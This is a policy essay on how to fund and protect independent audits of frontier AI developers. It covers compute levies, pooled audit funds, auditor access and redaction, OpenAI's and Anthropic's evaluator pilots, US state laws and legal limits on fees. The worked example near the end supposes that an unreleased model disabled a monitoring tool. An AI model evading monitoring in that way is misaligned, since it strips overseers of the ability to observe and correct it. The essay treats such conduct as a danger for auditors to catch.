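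In the illustrative audit budget of $180 million for eight developers, each audit costs about $22.5 million. A finding worth $1 billion is more than 40 times that. With a flat levy of $2 million per unit, the developer would owe $80 million whatever the auditor wrote. If the government applied the same multipliers to the levy, the favourable finding would be worth $40 million. Developers would still have reasons to want a good report, especially if a bad one could delay a release, but a flat levy wouldn't add to them.

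The reward for a lenient finding also rises with the permit price. At $80 million a permit, the difference between the two multipliers would be worth $1.6 billion. So the pressure on evaluators would be greatest when compute was scarcest, quite possibly because the government had tightened the cap in response to a new danger. If the permit price fell to zero, the multiplier would provide no financial reward for being safer.

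Lenient evaluations could also loosen the cap. If every developer obtained a multiplier of 0.75, the 150 permits would cover 200 units of compute. That would meet all demand in the year of strong demand, so the permit price would fall to zero even though no official had decided to raise the limit. The regulator could prevent this by issuing fewer permits as the average multiplier fell, but then one developer's good result would make permits scarcer for the others, giving them a reason to challenge that result.

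Christoph acknowledges that banking has a similar problem. Banks must hold more capital against riskier assets, and some may estimate the risk with their own models, which gives them a reason to produce low estimates. International regulators responded by barring banks from using their models to reduce total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what the standard method gives. A compute regulator could likewise restrict multipliers to a narrow range. Even with a range of 0.95 to 1.05, however, the developer in the example could need as few as 38 permits or as many as 42, a difference of $200 million.

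The regulator could also base the multiplier only on findings that back-checks can verify. But the multiplier would then leave out the harder judgements about catastrophic risk, and developers would focus on whatever earned the discount.

Bornstein and Bedi also mention a refundable deposit. A developer would pay before training a model and get the money back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set period. The refund would depend on what happened, so the developer would gain less from a favourable forecast. But it would gain more from hiding an incident, and a catastrophe that was unlikely in any one year would usually not occur before the deposit was due back.

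## Who should hold the money and choose the auditors?

A public body with its own legal powers should hold the money, and it should draw each developer's auditor by lot from a list of qualified teams. Pooling the payments stops a developer from withholding an auditor's fee. The developer can still delay access, fight over every paragraph of the report or hire the auditor's best people afterwards. A pool also creates a new target, because whoever controls it can influence all the audits at once. (Dollars in this section are US dollars.)

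### Choosing, paying and replacing auditors

Developers will want auditors they already know, and the fund's staff may favour former colleagues. A lottery among qualified teams keeps these preferences from affecting the choice, unless the developer can reject the result. If a developer could strike two of six teams without giving reasons, it would strike the two strictest, and its chance of drawing one of them would fall from one in three to zero. Objections should therefore require evidence of a conflict of interest or a security problem, and the fund should decide whether they are valid. The drawback of a lottery is that it sometimes picks a team that knows less about the developer's systems than another team does.

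Developers have good reasons to check who enters their offices. In November 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a six-week pilot inside OpenAI. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A developer could also use this power to keep out a critic. A separate vetting office could apply the same tests under published rules, but clearance would take time. If 15 auditors who cost $500,000 a year each had to wait three months, the delay would cost about $1.9 million.

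Developers and finance ministries will press for low audit fees, and audit firms for high ones. A flat fee rewards auditors for doing less work. An auditor paid $20 million keeps $2 million if it spends $18 million on the audit, and $8 million if it stops at $12 million. Hourly pay rewards auditors for working slowly. The fund could pay by the hour up to a published limit and hold a reserve for auditors who find something unexpected. It would then need expensive staff who can tell padded hours from hours spent on a hard problem.

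An auditor whose contract can be renewed has a reason to please whoever decides on the renewal. With a pooled fund, that decision belongs to the fund, which may prefer to avoid a public fight with a large developer. A single, non-renewable term removes this incentive, but each new team has to learn how the company works. If that takes six months, it uses up half of a one-year term but only a sixth of a three-year term. Three years seems a reasonable compromise, with a third of the developers changing auditors each year so that the fund never has to replace every auditor at once.

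### Getting in

METR and Redwood Research, the two nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, felt some pressure even though OpenAI wasn't paying them. Reuters reports that OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. METR and Redwood said that they had changed their report's structure and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but had made the changes themselves. They also acknowledged that they didn't want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced what they wrote and redacted.

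That admission is unusually candid. The researchers worried that they, or whoever came next, might lose access, and a levy wouldn't have changed that.

OpenAI's new pilot runs on similar terms. On 16 November, it announced agreements with Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, all of which study the safety or inner workings of AI models. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Transluce can examine a handful of models and selected internal tests, and can ask for more, but OpenAI can refuse. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides equipment and desks, but doesn't otherwise pay it. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

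Apollo may speak only to staff OpenAI has selected, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also complained that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

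The obvious safeguard is to give auditors a legal right of entry that covers private interviews, internal messages and unreleased models, with a referee who can settle disputes within days. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed in other industries had some way to give auditors access to confidential information. But each extra person with access could leak secrets that are worth a great deal.

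Some proposed protections against leaks would harm audits more than others. Reuters reports that companies and evaluators have discussed having company employees observe evaluators at work, which would make staff less willing to speak frankly. They have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If there were eight developers and six qualified teams, applying this rule to whole organisations would leave at least two developers without an auditor at any time. The rule would cause much less trouble if it applied only to individuals.

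### Getting the findings out

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that evaluators should control their own findings, but both reserve the right to redact confidential information. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI lets evaluators disclose major redactions but also wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. A short delay is sensible when a report describes a security flaw that others could exploit, but without a deadline, a company could delay publication until the finding no longer mattered.

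A right to redact can remove much of a report's value even when its conclusions stay intact. METR spent about 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and concluded that the company was improving some capabilities around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

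McCandlish may be right. But Anthropic would benefit commercially from the redactions even if he were wrong, and outsiders can't tell whether he is right.

Evaluators who depend on a company's consent can still publish criticism. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is a better result than many critics of voluntary audits would have predicted, but it comes from one relationship, in a year when Anthropic had publicly promised to welcome such scrutiny.

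OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public might learn nothing about a dangerous model until its release. Transluce's full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's managers but still part of the OpenAI group. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

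An investor writing in the Financial Express suggested that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold from the public version, which would still record the evaluator's conclusion and any serious disagreement. Few people would have the necessary technical knowledge, permission to see everyone's secrets and no stake in any developer. Reviewers would also make mistakes, and they would probably redact too much, because an unnecessary redaction can be reversed later but the publication of a secret can't. A rule that redactions expire after a year unless the developer justifies them again would counteract this tendency.

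### The OpenAI dismissals

In early October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed accused it of punishing them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Mikita Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property. Jasmine Wang said the stated reason for her dismissal was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had failed to get the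 IT department to remove that access.

OpenAI rejects this account. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes OpenAI's claim that the breach went beyond what the three had described. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem extended beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

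Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from the public evidence. The company hasn't published its investigation, and it has legitimate reasons to keep personnel matters private. The three researchers have an interest in presenting themselves as whistleblowers, and Wang's case seems to differ from the other two. They may have broken real rules that OpenAI enforced more strictly because of their contact with METR.

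For an audit fund, the risk that the remaining staff perceive matters nearly as much as the actual risk. An engineer who believes that talking to an auditor could end her career will say little, even if she is mistaken. The auditor may then never learn which logs to ask for, and no fee or method of appointment makes up for that.

A law could protect anything an employee tells an appointed auditor through a secure channel. If the company then dismissed that employee within, say, two years, it would have to give its reasons in writing and prove them to a tribunal. The protection would cover only what went to the auditor, so someone who sent model code to a rival could not claim it. Employers would face legal costs and would keep some people they have good reason to dismiss. Some employees would no doubt contact the auditor mainly to protect their jobs.

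### Standards and later jobs

Developers know more about their systems than anyone else, so they will have a large say in what auditors check. Even an honest audit can become a formality if its standard is too narrow. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

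The fund could appoint a panel to write the standards, give most of the seats to people without ties to developers, and publish every draft with the comments on it. Such a panel would work more slowly and sometimes misunderstand the technology, and a new training method could make its rules obsolete within months. Auditors therefore need paid time, perhaps a fifth of their hours, for questions that aren't in the standard. Developers would complain, with some justification, that they can't prepare for such questions.

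The prospect of a later job is harder to control because it can influence an auditor without anyone saying anything. An auditor who hopes to join a developer in two years has a reason to seem reasonable now. The best-documented case comes from American accounting. Some staff of the US body that inspects audit firms moved to the accounting firm KPMG, and former and current staff gave KPMG confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. One of the leakers was looking for a job at KPMG at the time. KPMG partners used the lists to go back over the paperwork for those audits, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

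A ban on auditors joining an audited developer for a year or two after they leave would help, as would a ban on owning its shares. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. The ban on joining developers makes recruitment harder, since the most capable candidates have the most to lose from it, but paying people while they wait would reduce this problem. If ten of a fund's 120 auditors left for developers each year and the fund paid each of them $300,000 to wait, the payments would total $3 million a year, less than 2 per cent of a $180 million budget.

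The same problem can affect a whole organisation. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work in the pilot is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an auditor. But no ordinary audit fee could compete with an offer of that size, so a fund would have to exclude any firm in takeover talks with a developer it audits.

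### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a pooled AI Assessment Fund in July 2025, more than a year before the promises of autumn 2026. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million for a company that invests $19 billion and $50 million for one that invests $100 billion. Philanthropists could also contribute. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and the fund would select and pay the assessors.

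Koivula and Tlaie also address several other routes to capture. Assessors would have to meet criteria for experience and security, and would rotate after a set period. They would have a protected channel for reporting interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. The channel is for assessors, but the OpenAI dispute suggests that a company's own employees need it at least as much.

The weak point is how the fund would start. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, a body that the leading AI developers set up and pay for, to bring together the founding members and provide the initial money. Their model is Germany's system of technical inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers, and it grew into the TÜV organisations that now inspect cars and medical devices.

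The comparison with boiler inspection helps their case in one respect, because it shows that an industry can create a serious inspectorate without waiting for a law. But a boiler explosion usually destroyed the owner's property and killed the owner's workers, so the owner had a strong reason to want an honest inspection. An AI developer would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and its rivals gain if it slows down.

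A voluntary fund also depends on its members' willingness to keep paying, and companies that never join pay nothing. Suppose five companies pay $40 million each, and one leaves after receiving a damaging report. The fund loses a fifth of its income, and the other four see that they can leave too. Assessors could take the threat of departures into account even if no member actually left.

Koivula and Tlaie point to a precedent for separating a fund's management from industry. The forum already has an AI Safety Fund, which the independent Meridian Institute operated. But they say the institute operated it "initially", so the precedent is weak evidence that such a separation lasts.

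An industry body could still start the fund if it gave up control from the start. The companies would commit three years of funding that they couldn't withdraw, and would have no vote on appointments or budgets. The fund's charter would require it to hand its assets to a public body once a law created one. If a developer refused these terms, that would be some evidence that it was reluctant to be audited independently.

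### An oversight board, or a market of regulators

Raji and colleagues propose an audit oversight board to supervise auditors. Such a board can accredit audit firms, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It needs far less money than a fund because it doesn't pay for the audits. Raji and colleagues also want auditors to be chosen and paid independently, which a board alone wouldn't achieve.

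*Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (2023), proposes instead that developers choose their own regulators. Governments would set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them, and each developer would have to hire one of them. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has an interest in how such a system would work. The argument for choice is that private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, in a field where governments struggle to hire experts. Developers could also leave a regulator that was slow or incompetent.

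A company could also leave a regulator for being strict. The government is supposed to prevent this by revoking the licences of regulators that miss their targets. That could work for fraud or privacy breaches, which happen often enough to count, but it seems much less likely to work for catastrophes, which are too rare to expose a lax regulator in time.

| Arrangement | Who holds the money | Who picks the auditor | Main weakness |
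|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assessment Fund | An independent non-profit | The fund | Developers can stop paying |
| Oversight board alone | Developers pay their auditors directly | The developer, from accredited firms | Developers can still pick lenient firms |
| Licensed private regulators | Developers pay their regulators directly | The developer, from licensed regulators | Regulators may compete on leniency |
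| Public fund | A body created by law | The fund, by lot | The government can starve or steer it |

The options in the last two columns could be combined. A government could license private audit teams, as Hadfield and Clark propose, and have an oversight board inspect them. A public fund would pay the teams and decide which developers each one audits.

### Three overseers that industry pays for

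The United States has long funded watchdogs through compulsory charges. The closest parallel to an audit fund is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the inspectorate involved in the KPMG scandal. Congress created it in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It inspects audit firms, but most of its money comes from the companies whose accounts those firms audit. Each listed company above a minimum size pays a share of the companies' bill in proportion to its market value. An auditor may not give a clean opinion on the accounts of a company that is behind with its fee, which makes collection easy.

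No company can reduce this bill by complaining about an inspection, but the board does face pressure from the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, appoints the board's members and approves its budget. The SEC dismissed one chair in 2021, and another resigned at its request in 2025. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board, but the plan failed in the Senate. For 2026, the SEC approved a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent less than the year before. The cut didn't save taxpayers any money, because listed companies and brokers fund the board.

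By law, the board also keeps the criticism of an audit firm's quality controls in its reports secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year. This encourages firms to fix problems, but investors may never learn which firms had them. Developers would want the same rule for AI audits.

Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products since 1992. In financial year 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. Every five years, the FDA negotiates performance targets with the industry and sends them to Congress with the proposed fees. One target is to decide on 90 per cent of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them.

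The fees achieved their main aim by letting the agency hire more reviewers, which cut typical approval times from about two years or more to around one. The effect on safety is disputed. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems later. The odds that these drugs would be withdrawn for safety reasons were more than five times as high as for other drugs. But withdrawals are rare, so this estimate is very imprecise, and FDA staff disputed the data. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster approval saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs caused the loss of at most 56,000.

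On those numbers, the fees did more good than harm. But the comparison with AI is imperfect, because a sick patient loses something when a good drug arrives late, while the benefit of releasing an AI model two weeks earlier goes largely to its developer. The more useful lesson is that the drug companies negotiated over speed, and the agency promised it. For many years, the law also restricted how much of the fee money could go towards monitoring drugs after approval. If developers bargain over what an audit levy may pay for, they will probably also ask for quick decisions and resist paying for anything after a release.

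The drug law has a rule worth copying, which lets the FDA collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding for drug review above a minimum. A similar rule could stop a government from using an audit levy as a reason to cut its AI institute's budget.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, roughly $800 million out of $944 million in 2025. Operators pay an annual fee of more than $5 million for each reactor, and applicants pay by the hour for reviews. At the 2025 rate of $318 an hour, an additional 1,000 hours of questions costs an applicant $318,000. Hourly billing discourages applicants from submitting poor paperwork, but it also gives them a reason to resent every question and gives the agency more income when it asks more questions.

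Compulsory fees didn't prevent the commission from being lenient with an operator. In late 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but let it run until February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that the staff had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The staff gave too much weight to the owner's finances even though the owner couldn't have withheld its fees.

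The fees have also become a way to control the regulator. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to enforce the deadline by limiting the hourly fees it could collect. If a review ran over, the commission would have to continue it without being paid. A government could limit the fees of an AI fund that billed by the hour in the same way.

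### A fund that likes growth, and a government that doesn't like the fund

An audit fund that relied on a fixed levy per chip-hour would lose money whenever its auditors persuaded a developer to slow down. Suppose developers use 20 billion chip-hours a year and pay one cent for each, which raises $200 million. If an auditor finds a serious danger and the developer cancels training runs that would have used four billion chip-hours, the fund loses $40 million. Even an honest director will find the argument for continuing the runs a little more persuasive if the fund is about to sign leases on new offices.

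Setting the budget before the rate, as New Zealand does, would protect the fund but raise the rate to 1.25 cents. The other developers would then pay more because one of them had behaved responsibly. Charging for average use over three years would spread out the change. If use was 20 billion in each of the previous two years, the average would fall only to about 18.7 billion, and the rate would rise to 1.07 cents.

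The fund would still have some bias towards growth, because a larger industry needs more audits and people who run organisations usually like them to get bigger. At the least, its directors' salaries shouldn't depend on the size of its budget.

The PCAOB's experience suggests that the government is a greater danger to a public fund than developers are, or at least that developers may find it easier to influence the fund through the government than directly. A minister who wants to attract data centres could refuse to approve the budget, leave board seats empty or appoint people who don't believe in the work. A vindictive government could order repeated audits of a company that had criticised it. The risk of such audits ought to worry developers and might persuade some of them to support strong protections for the fund.

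Several protections would make interference slower and more visible. The legislature could approve budgets three years at a time, and if it failed to agree on a new one, the old budget could continue with an adjustment for inflation. Different institutions could appoint the directors for staggered terms. The law could guarantee every developer one full audit per term and require published reasons for any extra one. The fund could save enough to operate for a year without income. For a $180 million budget, building that reserve over five years would add $36 million a year to the developers' bills.

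All of this makes the fund less accountable to voters. If it wasted money or fixated on trivial risks, an elected government would need years to correct it. These protections might also be weaker than they appear. In 2010, the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that had made it hard to remove the PCAOB's members.

### From payment to published report

The following design combines these safeguards. It uses the illustrative budget of $180 million for auditing eight developers, who use 20 billion chip-hours a year on average. The other numbers are also invented. In the example, developer A uses four billion chip-hours.

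1. **Budget.** A panel without ties to any developer publishes the audits it thinks necessary and what they should cost. The legislature approves $180 million a year for three years, before anyone calculates a rate.
2. **Payment.** The eight developers share half the budget equally, at $11.25 million each. The other half works out at 0.45 cents per chip-hour, or $18 million for A. A therefore owes $29.25 million, which it pays to a public fund outside any ministry, much as the EU's largest online platforms pay for their own supervision.
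3. **Appointment.** Six teams hold a licence. One did consulting work for A last year and another employs someone who owns A's shares, so the fund excludes both and draws from the remaining four. A objects to one member of the winning team. The vetting office finds no security problem, and she stays.
4. **Entry.** The team gets a single three-year term, with a legal right to see internal messages, unreleased models and the records of training runs. It interviews staff in private, and any employee can contact it through the secure channel.
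5. **A dispute.** An engineer tells the team that an unreleased model disabled a monitoring tool. A refuses to hand over the logs because they would reveal its training methods. The referee reads them and orders A to provide them within five days, on a computer that stays in A's building.
6. **An urgent warning.** The logs confirm the engineer's account. The team informs the government's AI safety regulator the same day, since a danger of this kind shouldn't wait for a report. The regulator decides whether A must stop using the model. Neither the fund nor the auditor has that power.
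7. **Back-check.** A second team repeats a fifth of the tests and compute calculations without knowing the first team's results. It finds one score that is clearly wrong, and the first team corrects it.
8. **A's reply.** A has 30 days to point out factual errors and fix security holes. It can attach a response of any length, but can't change the conclusions.
9. **Redaction.** A asks for 20 redactions. The referee allows 14 that would help attackers or competitors, and rejects six that would mainly spare A embarrassment. The public report describes the subject of each redaction and how much the conclusions depend on it. The regulator gets the full text.
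10. **Publication.** The fund publishes the report 60 days after receiving the draft, whether or not A is satisfied. It pays the team for its hours, at the same rate that it would have paid for a favourable report.

The process would produce about eight full reports in each three-year term, with shorter updates in between. Its weakest points are the referee and the supply of teams. A referee who sided with developers could leave the reports without evidence and still follow every rule, so the fund should publish how often each referee rejects a request. With only six licensed teams for eight developers, some teams would need two groups of staff, and conflicts of interest could quickly leave a developer with only one eligible auditor. In the first few years, the fund might have to spend more on training auditors than on selecting them.

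## Could such a charge become law?

Recent US court rulings leave Congress free to charge developers for audits, provided the law is clear about who pays and for what. New York and Illinois will start charging developers for state oversight in 2027. But the audit laws passed so far let developers choose and pay their own auditors, and the main proposals to tax data centres would spend the money on other things. (Dollars in this section are US dollars.)

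### What the states have passed

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law applies to any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, these companies must hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow the law's safety rules.

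Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, and can pick a different one the next year. Gujarat had roughly the same arrangement before its trial.

The auditor has a right to see everything reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer may forbid copying and note-taking. The developer makes its own redactions before it publishes the report, and state officials get only the redacted version. The law protects safety staff who tell the state, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a danger. It doesn't list the auditor among them, so an engineer in a dispute like the one at OpenAI might not be protected for what she told the auditor.

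Illinois requires audits, but New York's RAISE Act doesn't, and California has no equivalent duty either, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But New York will charge developers for its new oversight office. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), large developers must pay "pro rata shares" of all the direct and indirect costs of administering the law from 1 January 2027. A large developer that doesn't pay may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Illinois will charge for its own administrative costs in much the same way, and can add any shortfall from earlier years.

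Neither provision specifies how to calculate a pro rata share. Suppose oversight costs a state $4 million, and two developers have revenues of $400 billion and $10 billion. Equal shares would be $2 million each. If the state split the cost in proportion to revenue, the larger company would pay about $3.9 million and the smaller one about $98,000. New York's office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it could conceivably split the cost in proportion to compute. That would come close to a compute levy, but the money would pay for officials rather than auditors.

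A short amendment could turn the Illinois law into a pooled scheme. If the state appointed the auditors, their fees would become part of the administrative costs that large developers already have to share. The state's emergency management agency, which administers the law, would then have to learn how to choose AI auditors. The law already allows someone other than the developer to pay the auditor, because it permits the developer to pay but does not require it.

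California has done more to define who may call themselves an auditor. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates and doesn't require any developer to hire one. Developers do have one legal reason to hire one, because a court can consider an audit under a recognised standard as evidence if somebody sues over harm. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

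California may go further. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether to require evaluators inside the leading companies and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. California could adopt both measures and still leave developers to pay their own auditors.

### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte, would extend the Illinois approach to the whole country. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a compliance auditor every year. One with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a licensed organisation to assess its safety continuously and report at least every six months.

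The bill would give officials more power than Illinois does. The Commerce Department could read a licensed organisation's full report, review redactions and order extra assessments. The bill would also protect these organisations from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Some might refuse the work without that protection, but the protection would also remove one reason for them to be careful.

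The bill would require developers to pay the licensed organisations that audit them. Developers would also pay a federal fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. After the requirement took effect, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether the licensed organisations were independent of the AI industry.

A levy could use the bill's definition of AI development spending as its base. The definition covers training, modification, security and evaluation, however a company records them in its accounts. At a rate of 0.2 per cent, a developer that spent $5 billion a year would owe $10 million a year.

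| Law or bill | Audit duty | Who picks and pays the auditor | What developers pay the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | The developer | A share of administrative costs from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | None | The developer, if it wants an audit | A share of administrative costs from 2027 |
| California SB 813 | None | The developer, if it wants an audit | Nothing |
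| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Every year, plus continuous assessment of the largest | The developer | The cost of registration |

### Europe's platforms pay twice

The EU already charges large online platforms and search engines for their supervision. Its Digital Services Act, which regulates illegal content and other risks on online platforms, requires those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay the European Commission an annual fee. They must also hire an auditor at their own expense at least once a year.

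The auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result. It also can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous year, or have audited it for more than ten years in a row. But the platform chooses the auditor, even though the EU already collects a supervisory fee from the same companies. That fee shows that a government can make large technology companies pay for oversight, but not whether pooled payment improves audits.

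As in New Zealand's fisheries, the Commission estimates its costs first and then divides them. In the first round, the costs came to about €45 million. Each provider's share depends mainly on its number of users and can't exceed 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income. The AI Assessment Fund would apply the same percentage to investment instead of profit.

A platform that makes no profit pays nothing, and the others cover its share. Suppose supervision costs €40 million and three platforms have 200 million, 100 million and 100 million users. They would normally pay €20 million, €10 million and €10 million. If the third made a loss, the first two would pay about €26.7 million and €13.3 million, provided neither reached its own limit. Meta has complained about this. An AI fund with the same limit would have the same problem with loss-making developers.

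Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees in court. On 10 September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set them, because the Commission had put its method for counting users in decisions addressed to individual companies instead of in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The judges left the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgment became final, to give the Commission time to correct the procedure. The Commission called the correction purely formal and said it would adopt the method in a delegated act.

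The ruling did not reject the principle of the fee, but a similar mistake could delay a compute levy. Officials would have to decide how to count a chip that sits idle half the day, or one that two companies share. Settling such questions in letters to individual developers would invite the same challenge.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has no comparable fee for developers of general-purpose models. It lets the Commission evaluate these models and appoint independent experts to do so, which already takes the choice of auditor away from the developer. Without a fee, public budgets have to fund these evaluations. The Commission must review by August 2028 whether its AI Office needs more powers and resources. That would be a natural time to propose a fee, which would require new EU legislation.

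### Fee or tax?

In US law, a fee usually pays for a service or for the cost of regulating the payer, while a tax raises money for public purposes. The distinction matters most when an agency wants to charge companies without clear permission from Congress. In 1974, the Supreme Court held that a general law on federal fees let agencies charge only for the value the payer received. Most of the benefit of an AI audit goes to the public, so an agency that relied on this law to charge for audits would probably lose in court.

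*Loper Bright* concerned a law that was unclear about whether herring fishers had to pay for monitors on their boats. The main federal fisheries law lets the government require vessels to carry observers. It authorises charges in some fisheries, including Alaska's, but doesn't mention payment for monitors in the Atlantic herring fishery. The fisheries agency decided that herring boats should hire approved monitors themselves, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The fishers argued that Congress had named the fisheries that must pay, and theirs wasn't among them. The government answered that companies normally bear the cost of complying with a rule.

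In June 2024, the Supreme Court used the case to abolish *Chevron* deference, the doctrine that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. It didn't decide who had to pay the monitors. In July 2025, a district court in Rhode Island reconsidered *Relentless*, the companion case, without deferring to the agency, and still ruled for the government on that question.

That is one court's reading of one statute. A developer would have a better chance of defeating a charge if an AI agency had inferred its power to impose it from a general duty to promote safety. A legislature could guard against this by naming the payer in the law, as New York and Illinois did.

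States face further limits. In California, most new charges count as taxes and need a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature. The state constitution exempts charges that cover reasonable regulatory costs, including those of "performing investigations, inspections, and audits", so a levy to pay for AI audits might pass by a simple majority. The state would have to show that it collected no more than it needed and that each company's share was reasonably related to the work the company caused or the benefit it got.

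A state also can't tax all the compute a developer uses worldwide. Under *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady* (1977), a state tax on interstate business has to be fairly apportioned. If Illinois charged for every chip-hour a developer used anywhere, and all the other states did the same, the developer would pay 50 times for the same hour. A state can avoid most of this problem by dividing only its own costs among developers, though a developer could still pay for several audits of the same model.

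### Who sets the rate, and who can spend the money?

Congress doesn't have to set the rate itself. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a charge on pipeline operators that paid for federal safety programmes. Congress had told the transport secretary to base the charge on the length of the pipes, the volume they carried, the operators' revenue or a combination of these, and had capped the total at 105 per cent of what it had approved for the work. The Court held that Congress could leave the details to the secretary, whether the charge was a fee or a tax.

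The Court confirmed this approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, schools and people on low incomes. The FCC forecasts the fund's costs every quarter and sets the rate to match. The challengers argued that Congress had given away its power to tax because it hadn't set a maximum rate or amount. The Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. The law describes what the money is for and requires the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, which the majority read as both a minimum and a maximum.

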